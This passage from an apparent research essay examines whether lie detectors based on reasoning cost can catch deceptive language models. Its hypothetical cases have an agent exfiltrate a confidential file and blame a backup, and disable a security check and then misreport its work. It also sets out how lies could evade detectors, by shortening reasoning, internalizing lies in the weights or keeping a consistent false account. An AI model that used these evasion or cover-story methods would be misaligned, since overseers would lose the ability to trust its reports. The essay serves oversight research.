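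The earlier example of a 200-token lie shows how training could lead a model to do this. The detector caught 64 per cent of these lies, so under Cundy and Gleave's scoring they would get about 0.1 points on average. If the lies shrank to 161 tokens, the detector would catch only a third of them, and lying would score as well as honesty. At 120 tokens, the lies would average about 1.7 points. Each token the model cuts makes the lie slightly less likely to be caught, so the model can improve in small steps without having to find an unusual kind of lie by chance.

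For the same reason, DPO might offer less protection than it did in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. They suggest that DPO models failed to evade the detector because a single pair of answers gives little indication of why a lie succeeded. If the detector counts tokens, the lies that succeed are the ones with shorter reasoning, a pattern that should be much easier to learn from stored examples. Developers would also need examples written by the model they were training, since another model's token counts would be a poor measure of the trained model's effort.

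Models readily change how much they write when training rewards it. *DLER* and Arora and Zanette showed this with deliberate length penalties, but it can also happen by accident. *TRACE* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which a small model was rewarded only for how well it structured its reasoning, which then collapsed to a single claim with minimal evidence. Adding rewards for length and correct answers reduced the problem.

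A cost-based detector would probably also start out less accurate than Cundy and Gleave's, which caught about 91 per cent of lies at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. That corresponds to a d' of about 3.7 if the scores for lies and truthful answers follow normal curves of equal width. A cost signal with a d' of 2, as in the example, would catch only 37 per cent of lies at the same false positive rate. To catch 91 per cent, it would have to flag about a quarter of truthful answers. If the turning points from GRPO apply to cost signals, developers would have to accept many false alarms to avoid training a deceptive model.

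### Why evasion may have a price

The main argument for cost signals is that a model may be unable to lower its token count without making its answers worse. An activation-based detector can depend on features that have little to do with lying. Cundy and Gleave found that theirs relied somewhat on the answer's syntax, which a model can change with almost no effect on its lies. If a lie needs planning to fit the known facts, a model that plans less will tell a less convincing lie, and even the cheap labeller may stop preferring it.

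How much protection this gives depends on the lie. A false account of a long project might need a lot of reasoning to stay consistent, but denying a single incident, as in the chief financial officer example, needs very little. Most of the deceptive answers in Cundy and Gleave's experiment are short replies of this kind, so a cost-based version of it might give the detector little to measure.

Token counts also have the advantage that training against them is slower. The direct method in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* works out how each weight affects the detector's score and changes the weights accordingly. Developers can't do this with a token count, because it is a whole number that depends on a series of separate token choices. Instead, the model has to learn by trial and error which answers get a better score. The depth signal lacks this advantage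 because it is computed from activations.

Slower learning may only delay evasion. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a hint that gave away the answer. Some hints took up to three calculations to use. Models took longer to exploit the harder hints but eventually earned nearly full reward with all of them.

Wang and colleagues also built the existing method closest to a cost-based lie detector, but theirs looks for cheating that takes less effort than honest work, rather than deception that takes more. They cut off a model's reasoning at various points, make the model answer at once, and record how much reward the answer earns. A model that has used a hint can often give the rewarded answer early, whereas an honest model needs nearly all of its reasoning. In one test on mathematics, this method achieved an F1 score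 of nearly 1, compared with about 0.7 for a language model that read the reasoning. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) The length of the reasoning did not distinguish the cheating model from the honest one.

This is a reason to measure how much reasoning an answer needs rather than just count tokens. But Wang and colleagues expect that penalizing a model for a suspicious score would teach it to cheat without producing one, though they have not tested this.

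### The effect on honest answers

Pressure on a cost signal can also harm honest answers, depending on how training treats the ones the detector flags. In Cundy and Gleave's main protocol, a flagged truthful answer still earns 1 point, so the model has no reason to shorten its honest reasoning, as it would under a general length penalty. But the expensive labeller has to review every honest answer that takes unusually long, and many of these will be answers to hard questions.

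Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper version without this review, in which every flagged answer earns −1. If the false positive rate is f, the truth then earns

1 × (1 − f) − 1 × f = 1 − 2f

and it beats lying only when 3t − 2f is greater than 1. With a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the detector has to catch about 37 per cent of lies. With a rate of 30 per cent, it has to catch 53 per cent. In preliminary results, deception rose again at true positive rates above 90 per cent, where false positives became common, although this may have been due to a single run. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the cheaper version worked about as well as the original.

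A cost-based detector would produce most of its false positives on the questions that need the most reasoning. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 tokens to solve honestly and the threshold is 182. The detector would flag every honest solution, so each would earn −1, and the model would score better by guessing quickly. It might also become less honest, since Yuan and colleagues found that models recommended honesty more often after longer reasoning. Developers could reduce the damage by setting a separate threshold for each question, based on how long truthful answers to it usually take. They would then need answers they already knew to be truthful, and would have to update the thresholds as the model learned to reason more briefly.

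## Lies prepared in training and stored in the weights

A model can also do all the work of constructing a lie in training, before it is asked the question. People who have rehearsed a false name can give it almost as fast as their real one, and a model that has practised a false answer may likewise only need to recall it. The best evidence on how much work training can remove from the answer comes from experiments unrelated to lying, in which researchers taught models to give the results of long calculations without writing the calculations out.

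### Removing the reasoning and keeping the answer

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) introduced the basic method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They first trained models to multiply by writing out every step. For 12 × 34, a model wrote the partial products 48 and 360, then the answer, 408. The researchers then deleted the start of the working from the training examples and trained the model on what remained. They repeated this, deleting a little more each time, until the model went straight from the question to the answer.

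GPT-2 Small, a model with only 117 million parameters, learned to multiply pairs of nine-digit numbers this way with 99 per cent accuracy. Writing out the steps for such a problem takes 246 tokens, but the finished model wrote none of them and answered 11 times as fast. The same model got almost nothing right when trained only on questions and answers, so it needed the written steps during training.

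On seven-digit numbers, deleting 16 tokens of working per pass through the data gave worse results than deleting eight. A developer who gradually tightens a length limit to save money would be following a similar schedule, and might give a model time to learn to do work without writing it out, which it would not have learned after a sudden cut.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, call this process internalization. A model internalizes a procedure when its weights change so that it carries out the same procedure in far fewer steps. Strictly, the new, fast version has to agree with the old, slow one everywhere:

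fast(x) = slow(x) for every input x, with time_fast(x) < time_slow(x)

Real models often fall short of this. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 68 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems with written working, 51 per cent after Deng and colleagues removed the working, and 38 per cent when trained without any. GPT-2 Small also could not learn to do all the working for eleven-digit multiplication internally, but with part of the written working removed, it still got over 70 per cent right at four times the speed.

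Yu and colleagues (2024), whose results Tsilivis and colleagues describe as mixed, tried a more direct method. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answer questions by slow methods, such as rephrasing the question first. They kept the answers on which repeated attempts agreed and trained the model to give those answers immediately. Its accuracy at joining the last letters of two words rose from 30 to 98 per cent, compared with 44.5 per cent for the slow method. The approach worked poorly on school mathematics, but it taught the model to disregard a user's stated opinion without first rewriting the question to remove it. Developers could therefore use internalization to make honest answers quick as well.

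Applying these results to lies assumes that a model can absorb in training the work of deciding what to say instead of the truth. It probably can for the lies in Morales and colleagues' experiment, because ruling out the correct option and picking another is far simpler than multiplying nine-digit numbers.

### Where the work goes

The experiments give only weak evidence that, if reasoning tokens disappear, an overseer could find the missing work inside the network, where a lie would settle in a later layer. Tsilivis and colleagues trained models to keep a running total that wraps around to zero after six, for instance while adding 25 numbers in turn. A model that writes out its working reports the total after each addition. A model that had internalized the task could in principle do one addition per layer, and would then need about 25 layers.

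Models with four layers often learned the task perfectly, and some succeeded with one. For a fixed number of parameters, making the network wider helped more than making it deeper, and networks with 25 layers did rather badly. The researchers think the models did much of the work in parallel rather than in sequence. If a prepared lie works the same way, a model need not settle on it any later than it would settle on the truth.

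Theory allows both arrangements. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a model that works out whether a hidden set of digits contains an odd number of ones, with each layer handling one level of the calculation. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified single-layer network can learn a version of the same problem. Neither group measured settling depth, so the question remains open for the depth signal, though not for reasoning tokens.

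The amount of text a model writes can also be a poor guide to what it has learned to do. *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) describes training models on written reasoning about long documents, then scaling the change that this training made to the weights. At a quarter of full strength, one model's output grew from 61 tokens to 132. At half strength it grew to 1,637, because the model wrote its reasoning out. The researchers interpret this as one learned procedure that runs silently at low strength and visibly at higher strength. If they are right, a developer who suspected silent reasoning could try increasing the strength to see what appears, although nobody seems to have tried this with a lie.

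### Shorter reasoning as a side effect

A developer can unintentionally prepare a model to lie with little computation, because ordinary efficiency training rewards short reasoning. The reductions in length keep growing. *Better Starts, Better Ends* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on compressed reasoning, then had it learn from a concise version of itself. Its average response on a set of mathematics problems fell from 3,099 tokens to 1,115, while its accuracy rose from 86.2 to 92.0 per cent.

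Training a model to give shorter answers works less well on harder problems. A related method trains a model to imitate the answers it gives when told to be concise. According to FriendliAI's page *CRISP Qwen3 8B v2*, one version of such a model used 56.9 per cent fewer tokens on the same kind of mathematics problems with no loss of accuracy. On a 2025 competition, it used only 28.4 per cent fewer, and its accuracy fell from 70.4 to 58.8 per cent. Most lies that researchers have tested are much closer in difficulty to the easier problems, since they involve one known fact and one false alternative.

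Training with a length penalty probably shortens the reasoning behind lies even when the training includes no lies. All three length penalties that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested on competition mathematics also shortened the models' reasoning on a test of general knowledge. When the models gave advice to users with known opinions, their reasoning was up to 70 per cent shorter.

A detector can fail at this point even if lying still takes relatively more work. In the earlier example, truthful answers averaged 100 tokens, lies averaged 200, and the detector flagged anything above 182. If efficiency training shortens all answers by 70 per cent, truthful answers average 30 tokens and lies 60, and hardly any answer reaches the old threshold. Overseers can set a new threshold. If the standard deviation has also fallen by 70 per cent, from 50 to 15, d' is still 2 and the detector again catches 64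 per cent of lies at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If the standard deviation has only fallen to 30, d' is 1 and the detector catches 26 per cent of lies at the same false positive rate.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found something comparable for monitors that read the reasoning. A monitor's ability to spot the influence of a misleading hint depended less on the length of the reasoning than on how much training had shortened it. One model whose reasoning had been heavily shortened still wrote more than another model, but scored 0.49 for monitorability compared with the other's 0.83. Sometimes the reasoning still mentioned the hint, but only as agreeing with the model's own conclusion. In one Qwen model, the share of hinted answers with this kind of reasoning rose from 11 to 37 per cent.

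Shortened models also answered less consistently. In one test, where an Olmo model predicted diabetes from patient records, repeated attempts at the same record gave the most common answer 99.4 per cent of the time before training and 83.5 per cent afterwards. This matters for lie detection because Ren and colleagues' procedure treats a stable answer as the model's belief, so it is harder to say that any one answer is a lie when the answers are less stable.

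### What happens on unfamiliar questions

Internalized skills generalize less well than written reasoning. Tsilivis and colleagues trained their running-total models on evenly distributed numbers, then tested them on sequences skewed towards particular totals. Models that wrote out each step were almost as accurate as before, but those that had internalized the task often lost more accuracy. In two runs the researchers followed closely, accuracy on the skewed sequences fell as they removed more of the written steps.

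The models had learned a shortcut that worked on the kind of sequence they had practised. They had not simply memorized the examples, because there were far more possible sequences than training examples. A model that had internalized a way of lying might likewise handle new questions of a familiar kind but fail on an unfamiliar kind.

But the failure would not necessarily appear as extra effort. These models no longer wrote out any working, so they gave wrong answers as fast as right ones. A lying model in the same position would contradict itself quickly, and a detector that measures effort would register nothing unusual. The effort gap would return on unfamiliar questions only if the model went back to reasoning when it had no stored answer. Tsilivis and colleagues show that one model can have both abilities. After they trained a model on a mixture of short and long working, it could either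 answer at once or write out every step, depending on a hint in the prompt about length. Their result does not show whether a model would recognize for itself that a question needed the slow method.

This complicates the earlier prediction that a gap closed by training would reopen on questions the training did not cover. Overseers who ask such questions should look for contradictions as well as longer reasoning.

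### How many answers a cover story needs

Suppose an AI agent has copied a confidential file to an outside server and wants to blame a routine backup. An investigator could ask about 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the backup ran that night and whether the agent had network access. Twenty stored answers cover them all. If the investigator also asks one question about each pair of facts, and one about each group of three, the numbers grow quickly:

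| Questions about | Number of answers to store |
|---|---|
| Single facts | 20 |
| Pairs of facts | 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 |
| Groups of three | 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 |

The total is 1,350, and it assumes only one question for each combination.

A lying model can answer some of these questions without a separate stored lie. If it already has answers to whether the backup ran and whether the agent had network access, it can combine them to say whether both were true. An honest model has to combine two facts in the same way, so the question requires no extra work from the liar. Questions that the individual answers don't settle are harder for the liar, such as whether the backup finished before the agent lost network access. An honest model can recall the order of events, but a lying model must already have one prepared.

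The stored answers also have to agree with one another. If each of the 20 facts concerns an event, there are 190 questions about which of two events came first, and about 1.6 × 10^57 ways to answer them all. Only about 2.4 × 10^18 of those correspond to a possible order of events. A model that picked its answers independently would almost certainly contradict itself, for example by claiming that the backup preceded the login, the login preceded the copy and the copy preceded the backup. Someone or some process still has to work out a coherent story, but during training instead of when the model is questioned.

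A model could probably store enough answers. A story with 100 facts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, while Deng and colleagues used 808,000 examples to teach a tiny model to multiply. Getting the questions into training is harder, because reward can only prepare a model for questions that graders ask, and nobody is likely to ask 1,140 questions about groups of three facts. Stored answers would therefore cover common questions, such as whether the model followed its instructions, much better than the details of one night's events. Those details may not exist until after training ends, in which case the model cannot have stored answers about them.

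### A stored false picture

A model could avoid this growth by storing a false picture of the world instead of a list of answers. A novelist who knows an invented town well can say whether the church is visible from the station without having prepared that answer. A model with a complete false account of the night could read off the order of any two events, as an honest model would from the true account. New questions about old facts would then take the lying model no more computation than the honest one, however many facts they combined.

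The drawback is that the liar, like the embezzler described earlier, also needs the true account to carry out its plan. It therefore has to keep the two accounts apart and choose the right one for each purpose. Choosing may be easy when the purposes are clearly distinct, as when an overseer asks a direct question. It is harder when an overseer requests an action that depends on the fact it is lying about, such as deleting every copy of the file except those the backup made. Acting on the truth would expose the lie, and acting on the false account could destroy what the liar was trying to protect.

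If the investigator produces a log showing that the backup server was switched off, an honest model adds this to what it knows. A lying model must also revise its false account to fit the log, perhaps by inventing a second server. Training could not have prepared this revision, because the log did not exist then. A model that learned a false picture in training should therefore answer unexpected questions quickly but respond slowly to unexpected evidence.

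Nobody has shown that current models can maintain an elaborate false picture alongside a true one. The closest examples, in which a model conceals a single fact, come from the largest test so far of lie detectors on models trained to lie.

### Detectors tested on trained liars

*Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, aimed to compare lies that models are prompted to tell with lies they are trained to tell. The researchers first surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe it is blue, but it might instead have come to believe the sky is green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex.

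They therefore trained 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. For each hidden behaviour, they wrote instructions, collected the original model's answers under them, had another model tidy those answers, and trained on the tidied answers without the instructions. Some of the resulting models invented academic citations or deliberately failed mathematics questions in English. Others treated the user as a woman, or as a man, but denied knowing the user's gender.

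To check for real beliefs, the researchers gave some of the models tasks that depended on the hidden fact without mentioning it. For example, a model that thinks its user is a woman should use the feminine "je suis allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. On such tasks, one Qwen version acted on the intended gender 60 per cent of the time and the other 78 per cent. The models that failed mathematics on purpose considered doing so on 94 per cent of unfamiliar problems.

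The study tested four detectors, none of which measures cost:

- The Apollo probe, an activation-based detector, reads the model's activations while it gives its answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations when the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it lied.
- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and uses the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no".
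- The judge is another language model, which reads the full reasoning and the answer.

To test detection of lies requested by a prompt, the researchers asked 31 models trivia questions that the models could answer correctly, using 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. The table gives median results for the first three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of truthful answers that the detector does not flag, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

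| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge still reached 0.82 on trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

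Part of the collapse comes from the thresholds, which the researchers set so that each of these three detectors flagged 1 per cent of ordinary answers. That was too strict for the trained models. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, the Apollo probe's AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a d' of about 0.95, and the probe could have reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 instead of 0.52 with the best possible threshold. To find that threshold, an overseer would need labelled examples of the lies in question, which overseers of a deceptive model lack.

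Training also explains less of the drop than the table suggests. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the instructions about the user's gender without training it, the Apollo probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated-questions detector 0.51. Their AUCs were about 0.68, so some signal remained, but both detectors were already much weaker on this kind of lie than on the trivia lies. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its decline is the only one that *Did you lie?* attributes to training. That comparison covers only one type of secret in one base model.

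### Results by capability

On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the detectors. The Apollo probe scored 0.64 on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 0.91 on GLM-5.1, one of the strongest models tested. The Did-You-Lie probe followed the trend less consistently, scoring 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, which ranked highest for capability, and 0.82 on another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

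Part of the judge's improvement comes from having reasoning to read. It scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on four older models that answer without reasoning first, and at least 0.85 on nearly all the others.

Stronger models may distinguish truth from falsehood more sharply in their activations whether or not lying takes them extra work, so this trend does not show that lying takes more work as models improve. The researchers also tested the trend only on prompted lies, and their trained models came from two closely related versions of Qwen, so their results leave open whether it extends to trained lies.

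### Why this was not a test of prepared lies

Training had put the habit of concealment into the models' weights, but they still worked through much of the lie step by step when asked a question. Asked about the user's gender, one model reasoned that it knew the user was female and that it should deny this, and then denied it. The researchers had trained the models to reason this way so that they could verify what the models believed.

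The decline of the Did-You-Lie probe therefore shows that training can change the activations that accompany a lie even when the lie still takes work. It is unclear what this means for cost signals. A token count might have detected these models' lies well, since planning a denial uses tokens that an honest answer does not need. The study includes 78 questions about the user's gender and 80 similar ones about things the model has no reason to hide, such as hair colour, and the researchers have released the models. Comparing the length of the reasoning on the two sets would give a quick first estimate of the cost gap in a model trained to lie.

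A clean test would go further and remove the reasoning. Researchers could train a model to give false answers about facts it knows, at first with written reasoning about what to say, and then gradually delete that reasoning, as Deng and colleagues did with multiplication. The same model should practise truthful answers to an equal number of comparable questions, with the same deletions. Otherwise, a small gap between its false and truthful answers could mean only that it had practised the false ones more.

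The researchers would then have to show that the model still knew the truth, and they could no longer use its reasoning as evidence. Asking it directly would not be enough. *Did you lie?* reports that Llama 3.3 70B, without any special training, confessed to hidden behaviours it did not have on 17.5 to 20 per cent of questions. Tasks like the French translation are better evidence, because the model has to use the fact without being asked for it. Comparing the model with a second one that learned the same falsehoods but never learned the truth would show how much of any remaining cost comes from lying.

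Equal token counts would also be inconclusive. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training a model to answer calendar questions correctly while its written reasoning is about spelling words backwards. If this training succeeds, the reasoning has a normal length but is unrelated to how the model reaches its answer. A test of prepared lies should therefore also measure settling depth and check whether the answer changes when researchers cut the reasoning short or replace it.

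The kind of question that restores the gap would indicate what the model had stored:

| Question | If the model stored answers | If it stored a false picture |
|---|---|---|
| Practised in training | No gap | No gap |
| New, about the same facts | Gap returns, or the answers conflict | No gap |
| About new evidence | Gap returns, or the answers conflict | Gap returns, or the answers conflict |

Only the outcome in the first row could keep cost-based detection viable as a background check. If a model that demonstrably acted on the truth elsewhere still took longer to produce lies than equally practised truths, then holding back what it knows would require extra processing that preparation does not remove.

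## Whether more capable models lie more cheaply

Training prepares a model only for lies it has practised, or for questions it can answer from a stored false account. Greater capability could make lying easy on questions that training did not anticipate. Whether this would defeat a cost-based detector depends on which quantity shrinks as models improve. A prediction that the gap in effort between lying and honesty will close could refer to any of three quantities, and only one determines how many lies the detector catches.

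### Three senses of a shrinking gap

The absolute gap is the number of extra tokens a lie takes. The relative gap is that number as a share of the lie's total tokens. The separation, d', is the absolute gap divided by the standard deviation, and it determines a detector's accuracy.

Suppose lying adds 50 tokens to any answer, and the standard deviation is usually 30 per cent of the length of a truthful answer. The last two rows of the table are for a hypothetical stronger model answering the same short question.

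| | Truthful answer | Lie | Standard deviation | Relative gap | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 100 | 150 | 30 | 33% | 1.67 |
| Long answer | 10,000 | 10,050 | 3,000 | 0.5% | 0.017 |
| Long answer of predictable length | 10,000 | 10,050 | 30 | 0.5% | 1.67 |
| Stronger model, all answers shorter | 20 | 30 | 6 | 33% | 1.67 |
| Stronger model, only the lie shorter | 100 | 110 | 30 | 9% | 0.33 |

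At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, a detector would catch about half of the lies in short answers but only 5.2 per cent of those in long answers, where it would flag lies hardly more often than truths. The drop comes from variation in the length of long answers, not from the length itself. If long answers hardly varied in length, the detector would again catch about half of the lies, even though the extra tokens would still make up only 0.5 per cent of each answer.

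When the stronger model shortens all its answers, the absolute gap in length between its lies and its truthful answers shrinks by 80 per cent, but the detector works as well as before. When only the lies get shorter, the detector catches fewer than 10 per cent of them. Capability therefore threatens detection if lies shorten faster than truthful answers become shorter and more uniform.

In practice, the spread probably does grow with length. Morales and colleagues found that a minority of answers were far longer than the rest, so they analysed the logarithm of the token count, which turns ratios into differences. On that scale,

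d' = ln(lie tokens / truth tokens) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. If σ is 0.5, a lie that takes twice as many tokens as the truth has a d' of 1.39, whether the truth takes 100 tokens or 10,000. A lie that always adds 50 tokens has a d' of only 0.01 at 10,000.

So it matters whether lying multiplies the work or adds a fixed amount to it. A model has to decide to lie only once per answer, which suggests a fixed amount, but keeping an account consistent should take more work as the account grows. The experiment by Morales and colleagues can't settle this, because every answer was a single letter. The relative gap also didn't follow model size, since it was largest in Qwen, which is much smaller than GPT-OSS.

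### Work that leaves no tokens

The main reason to expect lying to take less effort for stronger models is that they can do more without writing out their reasoning. Researchers measure this ability with a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics without written reasoning, and that this figure had been doubling every nine months. The human times were Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long a typical entrant in an American school competition would need. Greenblatt thought these estimates were roughly reasonable but would have preferred to time real people.

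GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, appears to be well above that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test on 37 sets of tasks in which the model had to answer immediately, and the researchers checked that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. They estimated its time horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5. They had earlier predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

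The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the sets, which were too easy to show where its ability ends. With only the real short-answer tasks, the calculation gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten hypothetical sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail them all, and got about 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets that were too easy gave about 9 minutes. All these figures are for a 50 per cent success rate. For an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon was about a minute and a half with the hypothetical tasks included.

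A minute and a half is still much more time than a person needs to tell a simple lie. In most of the experiments on people described earlier, lying took a fraction of a second longer than telling the truth. But tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ in difficulty for a model, as the scores on individual tasks show.

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
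|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Sally-Anne problems | 59% | 99% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Open-ended strategic scheming | 36% | 85% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

In a Sally-Anne problem, named after a psychological test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and the solver has to predict where Sally will look for it. A liar also has to keep track of what someone else wrongly believes, and Astra can now do this without writing anything down. Solving Sudoku and KenKen is more like maintaining a cover story, because each number has to agree with many others. If the comparison holds, Astra could tell a plausible one-line lie without written reasoning but would struggle to invent a large, consistent story that way.

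A model can also do some of the work before its reasoning starts. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each mathematics problem, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers are unrelated to the problem, but extra text gives a model more computation. A long question might therefore let a model work out a lie using computation that a count of reasoning tokens would miss. But on a set of scheming problems with numerical answers, adding 10 to 100 numbers lowered the score by 10 to 14 points.

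A model that can answer without written reasoning may still write it in ordinary use. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra writes less reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often writes little or none. A detector can tolerate shorter answers up to a point. In the table of imaginary models, d' held up when all answers shrank together. But once a model writes no reasoning before either a lie or a truth, both counts are zero and the detector has nothing to compare.

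Changes in how developers build models may mean that less of the computation shows up in the tokens. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than language, through a technique called recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and other OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited the technique's use. Raschka, who analysed the reports, explains that a model of this kind uses the same layers more than once before producing the next token. It can still write out its reasoning, but it may need fewer tokens to reach an answer. Raschka adds that making a model larger would have the same effect. Overseers with access to the network could look for the hidden computation by measuring settling depth across all the passes, but a customer who sees only the token count could not.

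### Small models and harder questions

Much smaller models still have difficulty combining even two facts without writing out the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on questions about people's birth years. The models were at least 99 per cent accurate at recalling one fact. When they had to identify a person from one fact and then give that person's birth year, most did little better than guessing, and only the largest standard models reached about 50 per cent.

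A lie also takes at least two steps if the model first finds the truth and then picks something else. Two of the three models that Morales and colleagues tested are roughly this small, so their extra tokens may partly reflect a limitation that larger models don't have. The comparison is loose, because developers train commercial models of this size on far more text than the researchers used, and more training probably helps.

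If larger models simply do more work per token, lies won't necessarily become harder to detect. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that takes two reasoning steps for each one it writes down could reason twice as deeply in the same number of tokens. It could also reason to the same depth in half as many tokens, which would shorten truths and lies alike.

Harder questions should make models write out more of their reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that unwritten reasoning increases with model size but is less pronounced on harder tasks. This supports the earlier suggestion that overseers could ask harder questions to restore the gap in length between lies and honest answers, but harder questions lengthen honest answers too. If an honest answer takes 10,000 tokens, overseers won't notice the 50 extra tokens a lie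 needs. They need questions that are hard only for a liar, such as which file an agent opened next, which an honest agent can look up.

### What the questioner can check

A lie only has to be consistent with what the listener can check. In the earlier example, where an agent blames a backup for a copied file, an investigator who can check 20 facts can compare 190 pairs of facts. That number stays the same as the agent becomes more capable.

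Suppose a model writes one token for each pair it makes consistent, and the standard deviation of its answers is 100 tokens. A cover story with 190 pairs then takes 190 extra tokens, and d' is 1.9. If a later model can handle ten pairs per token, the story takes 19 extra tokens, and d' falls to 0.19 if the standard deviation stays the same. The standard deviation might not fall nearly as fast as the number of extra tokens, because honest answers to easy questions may have little room to get shorter. If an even later model can do all the checking without writing, the gap in tokens is zero. This is how Carlsmith's adult could beat children at werewolf without noticeable effort.

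The questioner can improve as well. An investigator who uses an AI system to search the agent's records might be able to check 200 facts, which form 19,900 pairs. At ten pairs per token, the cover story would again take almost 2,000 extra tokens. The number of extra tokens a convincing lie takes therefore depends on how capable the liar is compared with the questioner. A model that could easily lie to a tired employee reading its reports might have much more difficulty under cross-examination by another strong model.

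### Savings that grow with the model

Model growth may also help honest answering more than it helps lying. In the thought experiment about the diamond in the vault, an honest reporter could save time by reusing the predictor's work.

Christiano later explained that this saving in time could keep growing because it can be as large as the computation used for inference in the human model, which increases with the size of the available computers. Reusing parts of the predictor also reduces the honest reporter's complexity, meaning the amount of information needed to specify it, but by no more than the complexity of the human model, which stays constant however large the predictor becomes.

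Suppose, for example, that it takes a million parameters to specify how a person thinks. Reuse can then never save more than a million parameters. But suppose also that developers run this human model for a billion steps on today's computers, and for a trillion steps on computers a thousand times larger to get better conclusions. The most that reuse could save then rises from a billion steps to a trillion, so an honest reporter could stay faster even if translating the predictor's knowledge into human terms also took longer each year.

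These are only upper limits, and the comparison is with a human simulator, which never uses the truth. A model that computes the truth and then lies can do so with the same computation an honest model would use, so the saving in computation cancels out. Only the later work of constructing the lie remains.

That remaining work might still grow with capability, because people give stronger models longer jobs. An agent might spend a day rewriting a company's software and secretly disable a security check. It can write an honest report from what it learned while doing the work, but to write a false one it has to work out what the test results and logs would have looked like if it had left the check alone. The longer the job, the more it may have to invent, provided somebody looks at the details. If it only has to answer "no" when asked whether it disabled anything, the length of the job makes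 no difference.

Christiano's argument therefore suggests that detection is most likely to work on elaborate lies. The argument is about computation inside the network, which may increase without the model writing more tokens or settling on its answer later.

### Better detection in larger models

Activation-based detectors have so far kept up with larger models. Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated Cundy and Gleave's experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion. The same KL penalty lets models of different sizes drift different distances from their reference models, so the researchers adjusted the penalty throughout training to keep those distances about equal.

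With detectors set to catch 99 per cent of lies, undetected deception fell from 34 per cent of all answers after training in the smallest Llama model to 14 per cent in the largest. The researchers ran few experiments on the largest model, but the downward trend held when that model was excluded, as long as the detector caught at least 80 per cent of lies. In the Qwen models, the downward trend was not statistically significant when detectors caught 70 per cent of lies or less.

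When detectors caught 80 per cent of lies or fewer, larger reward models were better at learning that the labellers preferred undetected lies, which pushed the trained models towards deception. But larger models were also less deceptive before the final stage of training, and the KL penalty kept them close to that starting point. In twelve of fourteen analyses, the researchers could not tell which influence was stronger. Part of the fall from 34 to 14 per cent therefore reflects how honest the larger models already were, which is not evidence of how much work their lies took.

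The detectors were accurate at every model size, with an AUC above 0.98, and tended to improve with scale. But false alarms rose sharply when a detector's training data did not match the task. Detectors trained on the benchmark by Ren and colleagues and set to catch 90 per cent of lies also flagged more than 30 per cent of truthful answers in Qwen models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a detector trained on other models' answers could flag more than half of the model's own truthful answers. A detector trained on a model's own answers and applied to answers from elsewhere produced many more false alarms at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

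A mismatch could be even worse for cost-based detectors, because a threshold set on easy questions would flag nearly every honest answer to a hard question.

These results, like the improvement across 31 models in *Did you lie?*, don't show that lying remains harder than telling the truth in larger models. Activations could separate lies from truths more sharply even as lying became easier.

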